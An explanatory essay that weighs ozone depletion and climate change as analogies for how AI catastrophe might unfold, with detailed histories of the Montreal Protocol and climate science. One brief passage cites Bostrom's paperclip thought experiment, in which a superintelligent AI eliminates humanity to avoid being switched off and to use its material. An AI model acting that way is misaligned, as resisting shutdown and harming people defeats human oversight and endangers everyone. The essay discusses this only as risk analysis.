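# Climate Change and Ozone Depletion as Analogies for How AI Risk Might Unfold

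## What the comparison claims and how to judge it

Climate change and ozone depletion are the standard examples of a slow-moving catastrophe, in which many small contributions add up to severe harm over years or decades, with no single moment of disaster. Greenhouse gases from burning coal, oil and gas warm the planet by trapping heat. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to curb CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but greenhouse gas emissions have been much harder to reduce. Both cases now come up in debates about whether a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence could build up in the same gradual way, and whether anyone would notice and stop it.

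The worried version of the comparison appears in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, where the Carnegie Mellon philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) likens the build-up of harm from AI to the rise of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the sum may be irreversible. The essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is more hopeful and treats the climate movement as a model of patient work on a problem that nobody can solve today. It advises building organisations and relationships rather than panicking, because people will be dealing with the dangers of AI for years. Some doubt that the comparison can support strong conclusions. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a career getting people to care about climate change, finds the debates about AI strikingly familiar but warns that some AI risks may move a lot faster, which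 would leave less time to learn.

The disagreement matters because people use the comparison as a forecast. If the dangers of AI will appear gradually, and societies mostly respond to gradual dangers in time, governments can wait for clearer evidence before they restrict anything, but waiting is a mistake if societies mostly respond too late. Researchers once used analogies in a similar way to forecast responses to climate change itself. The political scientist Michael Glantz pioneered a method called "forecasting by analogy". According to Time magazine, he and his colleagues studied how American state and local governments had responded to events such as a 12-foot rise in Utah's Great Salt Lake, and used the results to predict how societies would cope with a changing climate.

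### How an argument from analogy works

To argue from analogy is to reason from a familiar case, called the source, to an unfamiliar one, called the target. The two are alike in some respects and the source has a further feature, so we infer that the target probably has it too. Here the sources are ozone depletion and climate change, and the target is AI. The further feature depends on the speaker. One may have in mind that the harm kept growing while people could see it, and another that the warning came early enough for a treaty.

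Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are similar. So the comparison doesn't fail just because a gas is nothing like a computer program.

Stated that simply, though, the form allows far too many false conclusions. *The Material Theory of Induction*, by the philosopher of science John Norton, lists several. Galileo saw depressions on the moon that resembled seas, but they hold no water. Whales resemble fish in many ways but have no gills. Counting similarities does not fix this, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica resembles the cold Mars of today more closely than it resembles the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years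 ago. But cold makes life harder to sustain, so ancient Mars is more likely to have had life.

An analogy's conclusion about the target case rests on a connection within the source case. In a 1966 study, the philosopher Mary Hesse pictured an analogy as a table with one column for each case. Similarities run across the rows, and causal relations run down the columns. She set three requirements. First, the cases must share some observable similarities. Second, the shared features must be causally related, in the source, to the feature the arguer wants to infer, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack a property or cause that is essential to the source.

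These rules are too strict in places. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and points attracted that fluid. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to points. Hesse's third rule has a different weakness, because what counts as essential depends on what the arguer is trying to conclude.

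Paul Bartha, another philosopher, later built an account around two conditions. The first, *prior association*, is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature the arguer wants to carry over. The second, *potential for generalization*, is some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would break it.

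Some might argue that climate harm kept growing although people could see it, so harm from AI will too. Anyone making this argument first has to explain why climate harm kept growing. The reason may be that each emitter keeps the benefit of emitting while the harm is spread over everyone, in which case we should check whether AI developers and users are in the same position. Or it may be that carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that stopping late does not undo the damage, in which case we should check whether harm from AI persists in a similar way. Which differences between AI and climate change are relevant depends on the explanation, so a long list of differences drawn up without one proves little.

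Norton is sceptical of the search for general rules of analogy. He thinks each good analogy rests on a particular fact about the two cases, which people have to establish by investigating. Bartha (2020) concedes that no universal formal schema for analogical reasoning exists. Both would still expect anyone drawing an analogy to examine the causes at work in each case.

A comparison can be sound for one conclusion and worthless for another, as the comparison of heat to a fluid shows. Heat passes from hotter places to colder ones much as a fluid runs from high pressure to low, and this likeness greatly helped the physicists who worked out the theory of heat conduction. The comparison also wrongly suggests that heat, like water in a closed system of pipes, is never created or destroyed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work convert into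 each other. Their discovery hardly affected the theory of conduction, because heat can flow through an iron bar without any conversion to or from work.

Whether AI is like climate change depends on what conclusion the comparison is meant to support. An exchange on the blog Astral Codex Ten went wrong because this was left unclear. The blog had mocked the argument that AI's present harms show worries about its future harms to be misplaced. It applied the same reasoning to the climate: hurricanes and wildfires are happening now, so nobody need worry about famine in 2100. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* quotes a commenter who objected that climate change now leads to more climate change later, while it is not certain that today's narrow AI leads to superintelligence. If he is right, the climate comparison cannot show that worse harm from AI is on its way. But the blog needed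 only the smaller claim that present harm is no evidence *against* greater harm later, and a single counterexample is enough to establish that.

The choice of comparison also affects what people conclude. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, taught 18 students about electric circuits. Some learned to think of current as water driven by a pump, some as water from a reservoir, and some as a crowd of mice pushing through gates. The students were then shown a circuit with two resistors side by side, which lets through more current than a single resistor. When they were asked how its current compared with that in a simple circuit, the mice group answered correctly 93% of the time, against 70% for the reservoir group and 58% for the pump group. (The groups had five to seven members each, so the exact percentages mean little.) Gentner and Gentner had expected this,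 because people who picture water tend to see a second narrow pipe as a second obstacle, although two narrow pipes side by side pass more water than one. These students got the circuit wrong because they misunderstood how water flows, and someone who misremembers how the world dealt with CFCs can go wrong about AI in the same way.

Some uses of an analogy don't have to pass these tests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, often to borrow concepts, to learn what would not work, or to get ambitious proposals considered. None of these purposes requires the two technologies to be closely similar. Climate history can help AI policy in the same ways. A forecast of how much time there will be is more demanding, because its reliability depends on whether the same causes are at work in both cases.

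### What "unnoticed" can mean

People who disagree about whether societies "notice" slow harm often mean different things by the word. At least six steps separate the first trace of a harm from its prevention: the harm becomes measurable, someone measures it, experts understand its cause, the public and its leaders come to believe the experts, governments or companies act, and they act while the catastrophe can still be prevented.

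Each of these steps can fail on its own. The blog post *Diamonds road map to collapse failure* (2007) reproduces a passage in which the geographer Jared Diamond describes a failure at the first step. He writes that societies most often miss a problem when it is a slow trend hidden by wide swings. His main modern example is a warming of about 0.01 degrees a year, hidden by erratic changes in the weather from year to year. For a long time the record was too short and too noisy to reveal the trend. The second step fails when the signal is strong enough but nobody is taking readings. The third fails when there are plenty of readings but no accepted explanation of them.

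In 1988 Lester Brown of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, told The Christian Science Monitor that societies have to cross "a certain threshold of awareness and concern" before politics can respond. Some historians and analysts in the same article thought people react strongly to a crisis they expect to affect them directly, such as toxic waste, and much less to a "creeping" problem such as acid rain.

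Believing in a risk doesn't guarantee action on it either. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, argues that the public has heard the warnings about both AI and the climate, but that political will is missing. She cites polling in which the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in September 2025. These figures support her only in part, because people can be more concerned than excited about AI without believing it will cause a catastrophe. They do show that opinion can shift, but they don't measure policy.

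Action can also come too late or do too little. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) lists what forty years of climate policy have produced, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars for cutting emissions. He calls this response enormous compared with anything done about AI, but still not enough. A report on slow problems from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the worst outcome, in which a problem passes a tipping point after which no effort can prevent disaster.

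Separating the steps resolves some of the disagreement. A writer who says the world noticed climate change early may mean that scientists understood it early, and one who says the world noticed late may mean that governments did little for decades. Both can be right, and they disagree about AI only if they expect the response to it to stall at different steps, or if only one of them expects it to stall.

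### Two senses of "slow"

"Slow" is ambiguous too. In the plainest sense, a harm is slow if it takes many years, but people disagree even about which harms fit that description. The Environmental Law Institute's *Blindsided by Change* says that ozone depletion "emerged fairly rapidly" and reserves the label of slow threat for problems such as climate change, soil erosion and species extinction.

The other sense is relative to how fast institutions respond. The *warning time*, W, is the interval between the first credible evidence of a danger and its point of no return. The *response time*, R, is the time institutions need to get from that evidence to effective action. A harm is slow in the relative sense when W is longer than R. A harm can easily be slow in one sense but not the other. Experts who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor in 1988 thought that political consensus on the problem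 under discussion could take four more years, legislation another three or four, and carrying it out 20 to 50, which gives an R of 27 to 58 years. Almost anyone would call a danger with 25 years of warning slow, yet it would reach its point of no return before a process like that one finished. But three years of warning may be ample for a company that can withdraw a faulty product in a week.

R therefore depends on who is supposed to respond. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports a conversation with Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, who put the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention at 90%. His reasons were largely that AI development will be fairly gradual and that researchers will correct safety problems as they arise. These researchers already work in the field and don't need a treaty to act. Someone who thinks only an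 international agreement would be enough would face a much larger R, and could accept Shah's view of the pace of development while rejecting his optimism.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The term "AI catastrophe" covers more than one kind of event. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity's potential never recovers. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI might cause either outcome.

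Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system has the single goal of making paperclips. It eliminates humanity because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it could use.

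Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions. Together they gradually weaken the systems a society depends on, such as markets, democratic institutions and trust between people, until an event triggers a collapse from which the society cannot recover. That event may be a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed.

The definitions of "decisive" and "accumulative" don't specify how fast a catastrophe unfolds. Kasirzadeh draws the two paths as curves on a chart whose time axis has no units, and explains that the real timing is uncertain. Accumulation could take forty years or four. A decisive catastrophe could follow a long, public run-up if companies spent years building the system that eventually caused it. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through gradual disruptions but, unlike a purely slow-moving one, ends in a sudden collapse.

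## Ozone depletion: what was known and what was done

The ozone story is encouraging in outline. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, governments agreed on a treaty in 1987, and the layer is now slowly recovering. But scientists had expected a mild, gradual loss spread over the whole globe, and they were surprised when a severe loss developed over Antarctica in only a few years.

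### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists working for General Motors developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia, which is toxic. CFCs were suitable because they react with almost nothing, but the same stability lets them reach the stratosphere. They barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out of the air, and the reactive molecules that break down most pollutants near the ground don't break down CFCs. Ultraviolet light of a short enough wavelength would split them, but oxygen and ozone absorb nearly all of it before it reaches the lower atmosphere. So a CFC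 molecule released from an aerosol drifts for years until air currents carry it up to the stratosphere.

Once it has risen above most of the ozone, the stronger ultraviolet light there knocks a chlorine atom off it. The free chlorine then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom, and the two oxygen atoms bond and release the chlorine. The chlorine can then repeat the cycle, so a single atom can destroy something like 100,000 ozone molecules. It would destroy even more if chlorine were not repeatedly converted into hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone.

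The second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful about 40 kilometres up but scarce lower down, where most of the ozone is. Anyone who knew only these reactions would expect a modest loss, mainly at high altitude.

The chemistry is different over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the air above the continent, which cools in the darkness to around −80°C. Thin clouds form in this air, although the stratosphere is normally too dry for them. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react to produce chlorine gas. Little ozone disappears until the end of winter, when returning sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms. There is then so much chlorine monoxide that its molecules react with one another, which frees the chlorine again without the need for loose oxygen atoms. Within weeks, most of the ozone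 between about 12 and 20 kilometres is gone. The Arctic has the same chemistry, but its winters are usually warmer and its vortex breaks up sooner.

The "ozone hole" is the region where this happens each spring. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units. A hundred units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure and 0°C, and a typical reading is about 300. NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* (2026), a page of daily satellite statistics, puts the edge of the hole at 220 units and treats lower readings over Antarctica as the result of ozone loss caused by people.

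### The warning of 1974 and the first response

Scientists warned of ozone depletion before anyone had detected it. As Andersen, Rockström and colleagues recount in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, the chemist Paul Crutzen had argued from 1970 that nitrogen oxides from human activity could deplete ozone, and in 1971 James Lovelock reported that CFCs were building up in the air, though he thought them harmless at the time. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, found nothing in the lower atmosphere that would remove CFCs and concluded that they would break apart in the stratosphere. They published the result in *Nature* in 1974, and also called for a boycott of CFC spray cans.

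Consumers in North America and Scandinavia responded. The United States then banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Denmark, Japan, Norway, Sweden and Taiwan also banned or restricted sales. In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), Solomon, an MIT atmospheric chemist who later worked out much of the Antarctic chemistry, stresses the role of consumers. She says people in the United States moved away from CFC deodorants and hairsprays before it was clear that a large hole would form, but most of Europe did not follow.

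According to Andersen and colleagues, emissions grew steadily until 1975, stayed flat until 1984, and rose quickly again from 1985 to 1987. Aerosol use kept falling during the flat period, but producers made up for the lost sales by promoting other uses, such as cleaning electronics. Andersen and several of his co-authors spent years working on the treaty, and they credit the boycott generously, but even on their figures it only delayed further growth in emissions.

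The producers also resisted. DuPont, the largest, said in the mid-1970s that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were hazardous, but argued that the danger was only a theory. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to limit CFC production for uses other than aerosols, producers and industrial users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the limits. The agency let the plan lapse under the Reagan administration.

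Their case looked stronger over time because the predicted ozone loss shrank. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. Its estimate fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, as chemists measured the reaction rates more accurately. A sensible official following the science would therefore have worried less in 1984 than in 1979. Solomon summarizes the early expectation as a loss of a few percent in a hundred years, and compares this to how people used to talk about climate change.

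### The hole nobody predicted

Governments kept negotiating anyway, and in March 1985 twenty countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but set no limits on CFCs. At the time, almost nobody knew that ozone over Antarctica had already fallen sharply.

In 1984 Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, reported unusually low ozone at the Syowa station in Antarctica, but his record was short and his report attracted little attention. The British Antarctic Survey had a much longer record, having measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s with a ground-based instrument that compares the strength of sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin saw the spring readings drop year after year. They first suspected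 the ageing instrument, but a replacement gave low readings too. In May 1985 they reported in *Nature* that average October ozone had fallen by roughly a third, from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. They proposed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible.

In 1974, chemists correctly warned that CFCs would deplete ozone. They did not predict such a large loss over the South Pole in the 1980s, because their models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. The warning led people to watch ozone closely and to consider CFCs as a possible cause of any loss, but anyone who used the forecast to judge how much time was left would have been wrong by decades.

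### Did NASA's software throw away the evidence?

According to a well-known story, NASA could have found the hole years earlier. Its Nimbus-7 satellite had been mapping ozone since late 1978, but the story goes that the software rejected the low Antarctic readings as impossible, so nobody saw them until NASA went back to its archive after Farman's paper. People tell the story as a warning about automated filters and blind trust in theory.

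The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units as suspect, because no reliable measurement had ever been that low. But it didn't delete the readings, and scientists at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center checked the flags. Richard McPeters, who headed the ozone processing team there, later explained that they noticed a sudden jump in low values in 1984, while working through the data for October 1983. They first had to rule out a fault in the satellite instrument. This was harder because a ground station at the South Pole was reporting normal ozone for the same period, and those readings only later turned out to be wrong. The team decided that the low values were real and submitted a paper for a conference in Prague in August 1985. Farman's group published in May, three months before the conference.

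NASA still uses data from the ozone instrument on Nimbus-7 for 1979 to 1992 in its record of the ozone hole. In 1986, NASA scientists published maps from the same instrument showing that the loss covered all of Antarctica, which a single station like Halley Bay could not have established.

Someone looked at the low readings of October 1983 within a year, and the NASA team then spent a few more months checking them, so the software did not hide them for years. A milder version of the parable does hold up. Both groups were taking measurements with good instruments, but the readings were so far from what they expected that they began by doubting the instruments. The delay came from deciding whether to believe the measurements.

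### The treaty and its tightening

Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to halve production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, and to freeze those of halons, related bromine-releasing chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply.

Nobody had yet proved what caused the ozone hole. One group of researchers blamed CFCs, but others thought that changes in air movement, or natural nitrogen compounds linked to the solar cycle, might explain it. Drollette notes that Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986 to study the chemistry there. The evidence that convinced most scientists came from research flights out of southern Chile in August and September 1987, which showed that ozone dropped sharply exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. NASA announced the first results two weeks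 after delegates had signed the Montreal Protocol.

Whether the hole led to the treaty is therefore debatable. Solomon thinks its discovery played a large part in winning many countries' support. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the delegates deliberately set the hole aside because its cause was still unknown, and negotiated on the basis of the older global forecasts. Both accounts can be true, since delegates can leave a subject off the agenda and still feel pressure about it from voters and newspapers at home.

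Even with full compliance, the original cuts would have left chlorine in the stratosphere rising well into the twenty-first century. The treaty worked because governments kept tightening it. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996 and added limits on HCFCs, the less damaging substitutes that many manufacturers had adopted. Developing countries stopped making CFCs by 2010. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, a later group of substitutes that do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. All this was much easier because substitutes were available and few companies were involved.

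### What the treaty achieved

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to a November 2026 statement by the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades or longer and still leak from old refrigerators and foam insulation. The level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. In a 2025 NASA release, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) said it had since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared.

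The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to long-term recovery. In 2025 it averaged 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the fifth smallest since 1992 (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025). The World Meteorological Organization's ozone bulletin (WMO, 2026) also reports the mass of missing ozone, which peaked in 2025 at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. In 2026 the hole averaged about 25 million square kilometres, the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to an unusually strong and lasting polar vortex, and notes that ozone within the hole stayed above the levels of the worst years in the early 2000s. According to Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research, the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles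 larger if the air had contained as much chlorine as in 2000. Someone who read only the headlines in those two years could have concluded first that the problem was nearly over and then that the treaty had failed.

Because weather causes such wide swings in the hole's size, a run of smaller holes doesn't prove that the treaty is responsible. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues addressed this with a method that climate scientists use to separate human influence from natural variation. They used computer models to work out the pattern of recovery, by month and altitude, that falling levels of ozone-depleting substances should produce, then looked for it in satellite data from 2005 onwards. The observations matched the pattern, and by 2018 the match was close enough for the team to rule out natural variation as the explanation with 95% confidence. This is stronger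 evidence than a shrinking area, because a few mild winters could shrink the hole but would be unlikely to reproduce the full pattern.

If current policies stay in place, the ozone layer should fully recover to its 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Those dates come from the 2022 edition of the scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish every four years. The next edition is appearing in stages, with the full report due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). News reports differ on the Antarctic date. Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026), a Greek report on data from the European Space Agency, gives the 2060s, while ABC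 News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s.

One reason to expect a later date is that the treaty still lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that the assumption was wrong and that far more is escaping. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

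### The CFC-11 episode

The treaty has also survived a serious violation. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas once common in foam insulation, were falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so someone was evidently making it in secret. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to about their earlier level.

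Durwood Zaelke, who heads an environmental institute in Washington, regards the episode as another success for the treaty. In South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, he credits the atmospheric monitoring that the treaty requires. That is fair, but the first published report of the extra emissions came about five years after they began. They stopped only one or two years later. Some of the gas is still sealed inside foam and will leak out over the coming decades.

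Detection depended partly on where the stations happened to be. Large parts of the world have no station close enough to trace emissions to a region. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed building more in the global South but, according to the Ozone Secretariat, could not agree on the arrangements. At the same meeting they considered the gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the larger amount that scientists observe in the air. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas, so this gap matters more for the climate than for ozone.

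### Where ozone falls on the six steps

The steps from a measurable harm to timely action did not happen in order. Scientists could measure ozone long before there was any harm to find. A Swiss series of readings from Arosa and Davos, which reached its hundredth year in 2026 (*Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico*, 2026), gives them a baseline from before CFCs. The third step, understanding the cause, came in 1974, before anyone had measured a loss. Public concern and the first bans followed within four years, when the slow, worldwide thinning that Molina and Rowland had in mind was still only a prediction.

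Instruments detected the Antarctic ozone hole in the early 1980s, scientists accepted it as real in 1984 and 1985, and they established its cause in 1987. Governments were able to respond within a few years, largely because they had spent the previous decade arguing about a different, milder version of the problem. By the time the hole appeared, they already had a suspected cause, a framework convention and a draft treaty under negotiation.

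They acted too late to prevent the ozone hole, which will keep opening every spring for roughly another forty years. But they did act early enough to prevent severe ozone losses over the rest of the world, which Solomon thinks would have occurred by about 2050.

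## Climate change: what was known and what was done

As with ozone depletion, scientists could explain climate change before anyone had shown that it was doing harm. But the Montreal Protocol came only 13 years after the warning about CFCs, while the first climate treaty came 96 years after the first calculation of how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet. For about half of those 96 years, hardly anyone regarded the warming as a danger. By 1979 scientists had a good estimate of how large it would be, yet emissions have grown by more than half since 1990.

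### From Arrhenius to Keeling

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Water vapour and carbon dioxide let most of the sunlight in but absorb much of the infrared and send part of it back down. John Tyndall measured this absorption around 1860. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who mainly wanted to explain the ice ages, calculated how changes in carbon dioxide would affect the Earth's temperature. He took into account that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps still more heat, and concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. At the rate people were then burning coal, a doubling would have taken thousands of years, and he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

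Most physicists soon dropped the idea, because an experiment in 1900 seemed to show that the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the infrared it could, so adding more would make no difference. The objection was wrong because heat escapes to space from the upper atmosphere, at the height where the air above is thin enough to let it through. Extra carbon dioxide raises that height to where the air is colder and gives off less heat, so the planet warms until it again loses as much heat as it receives. Physicists only worked this out in detail in the 1950s.

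Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, had meanwhile searched old weather records for signs of warming. In 1938 he reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.3°C in fifty years, and attributed roughly half of the rise to carbon dioxide from burning fuel. The professional meteorologists who heard his paper were doubtful, but his temperature curve agrees closely with modern reconstructions. Like Arrhenius, he expected the warming to do good, partly by holding off the next ice age.

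Many scientists also assumed that the oceans would absorb the extra gas. Charles David Keeling tested this by measuring carbon dioxide in the air, starting in 1958 on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from factories and cities. His first readings were around 315 parts per million. The level fell each summer as northern plants grew and rose each winter as they decayed, but within a few years Keeling could see that the yearly average was rising. In 2026 the level will average 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

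### The warnings to governments

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers sent him a report on pollution with an appendix on carbon dioxide, written by a group under the oceanographer Roger Revelle. The group expected the amount in the air to rise by close to 25% by 2000, perhaps enough to change the climate markedly. The only remedy they discussed was to offset the warming, for instance by scattering reflective particles over the sea, and they did not propose burning less fuel.

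Few scientists in the 1970s expected a new ice age, though some newspapers warned of one. The northern hemisphere had cooled slightly since the 1940s, partly because sulphur pollution reflects sunlight. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, reviewed research papers from 1965 to 1979 and found 7 that predicted cooling, 44 that predicted warming and 20 that were neutral.

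In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney whether the warming forecasts were sound. The group estimated *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, at about 3°C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. To get the range, the group took the results of two climate modelling teams, about 2°C and 4°C, and added half a degree at each end. It looked hard for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible, and found none. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021, but had narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C.

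Charney's group also pointed out that the oceans take decades to warm, so by the time people could see the climate changing, much more change would already be unavoidable. According to the foreword to their report, which came out eleven years before the first IPCC report, governments might therefore wait too long if they waited for proof.

Climate change reached the general public on 23 June 1988, when James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute, told a US Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Many of his colleagues thought he was claiming too much. Governments set up the IPCC the same year, and its first report, in 1990, was more cautious than Hansen. The report stated with certainty that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, and it predicted about 0.3°C of warming per decade if nothing changed. But it said it might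 take another ten years or more to distinguish the observed warming from natural variation. In 1995 the IPCC found a discernible human influence on the climate.

Before that finding, governments had already signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It committed them to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but did not specify that level. Rich countries also agreed to a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

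### How good the early forecasts were

A forecast of warming combines a guess about how much greenhouse gas people will emit with a calculation of how strongly the climate will respond. Scientists can only be expected to get the second part right. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested 17 projections, from 14 models published between 1970 and 2007, in two ways. It first compared the projected warming with what thermometers recorded after publication, and 10 of the 17 projections matched. It then compared the amount of warming for a given increase in heat-trapping, which removes most of the error due to wrong guesses about emissions, and 14 matched.

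Hansen's 1988 projections show why the second test matters. The middle of his three scenarios projected clearly faster warming than occurred, mainly because he assumed higher methane and CFC levels than there turned out to be. The Montreal Protocol was one reason the levels were lower. His model was much more accurate about how much warming a given amount of gas would cause.

Exxon's scientists had reached similar results in private. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, gathered every warming projection they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003, and put them through much the same tests. Depending on the test, between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, close to what happened. They also scored each projection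 on a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming no change in temperature. Exxon's projections averaged 72%, and Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 38% and 66%.

ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled the public. Oreskes is a prominent critic of the company, but anyone can check the comparison, because it only sets graphs from the documents against temperature records. It shows that the company's scientists accepted the mainstream view while its executives were publicly calling the science too uncertain to act on. It doesn't show that Exxon had secret knowledge, since its staff had taken some of the projections from outside research and governments could read much the same forecast in the Charney report.

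These tests cover global average temperature, which is easier to forecast than regional rainfall or the collapse of an ice sheet. Still, poor forecasting can't be the main reason governments were slow to act on global warming. They agreed to limit CFCs even though the forecasts had missed the ozone hole, and they responded much more slowly to warming, which had been forecast far better.

### Organised doubt

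By the 1990s, experts largely agreed that people were warming the planet, but much of the public, especially in the United States, thought experts still disagreed. Companies with a stake in fossil fuels worked to create that impression. In 1989, oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions. Its own technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute wrote a plan, which soon leaked, in which it defined success as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

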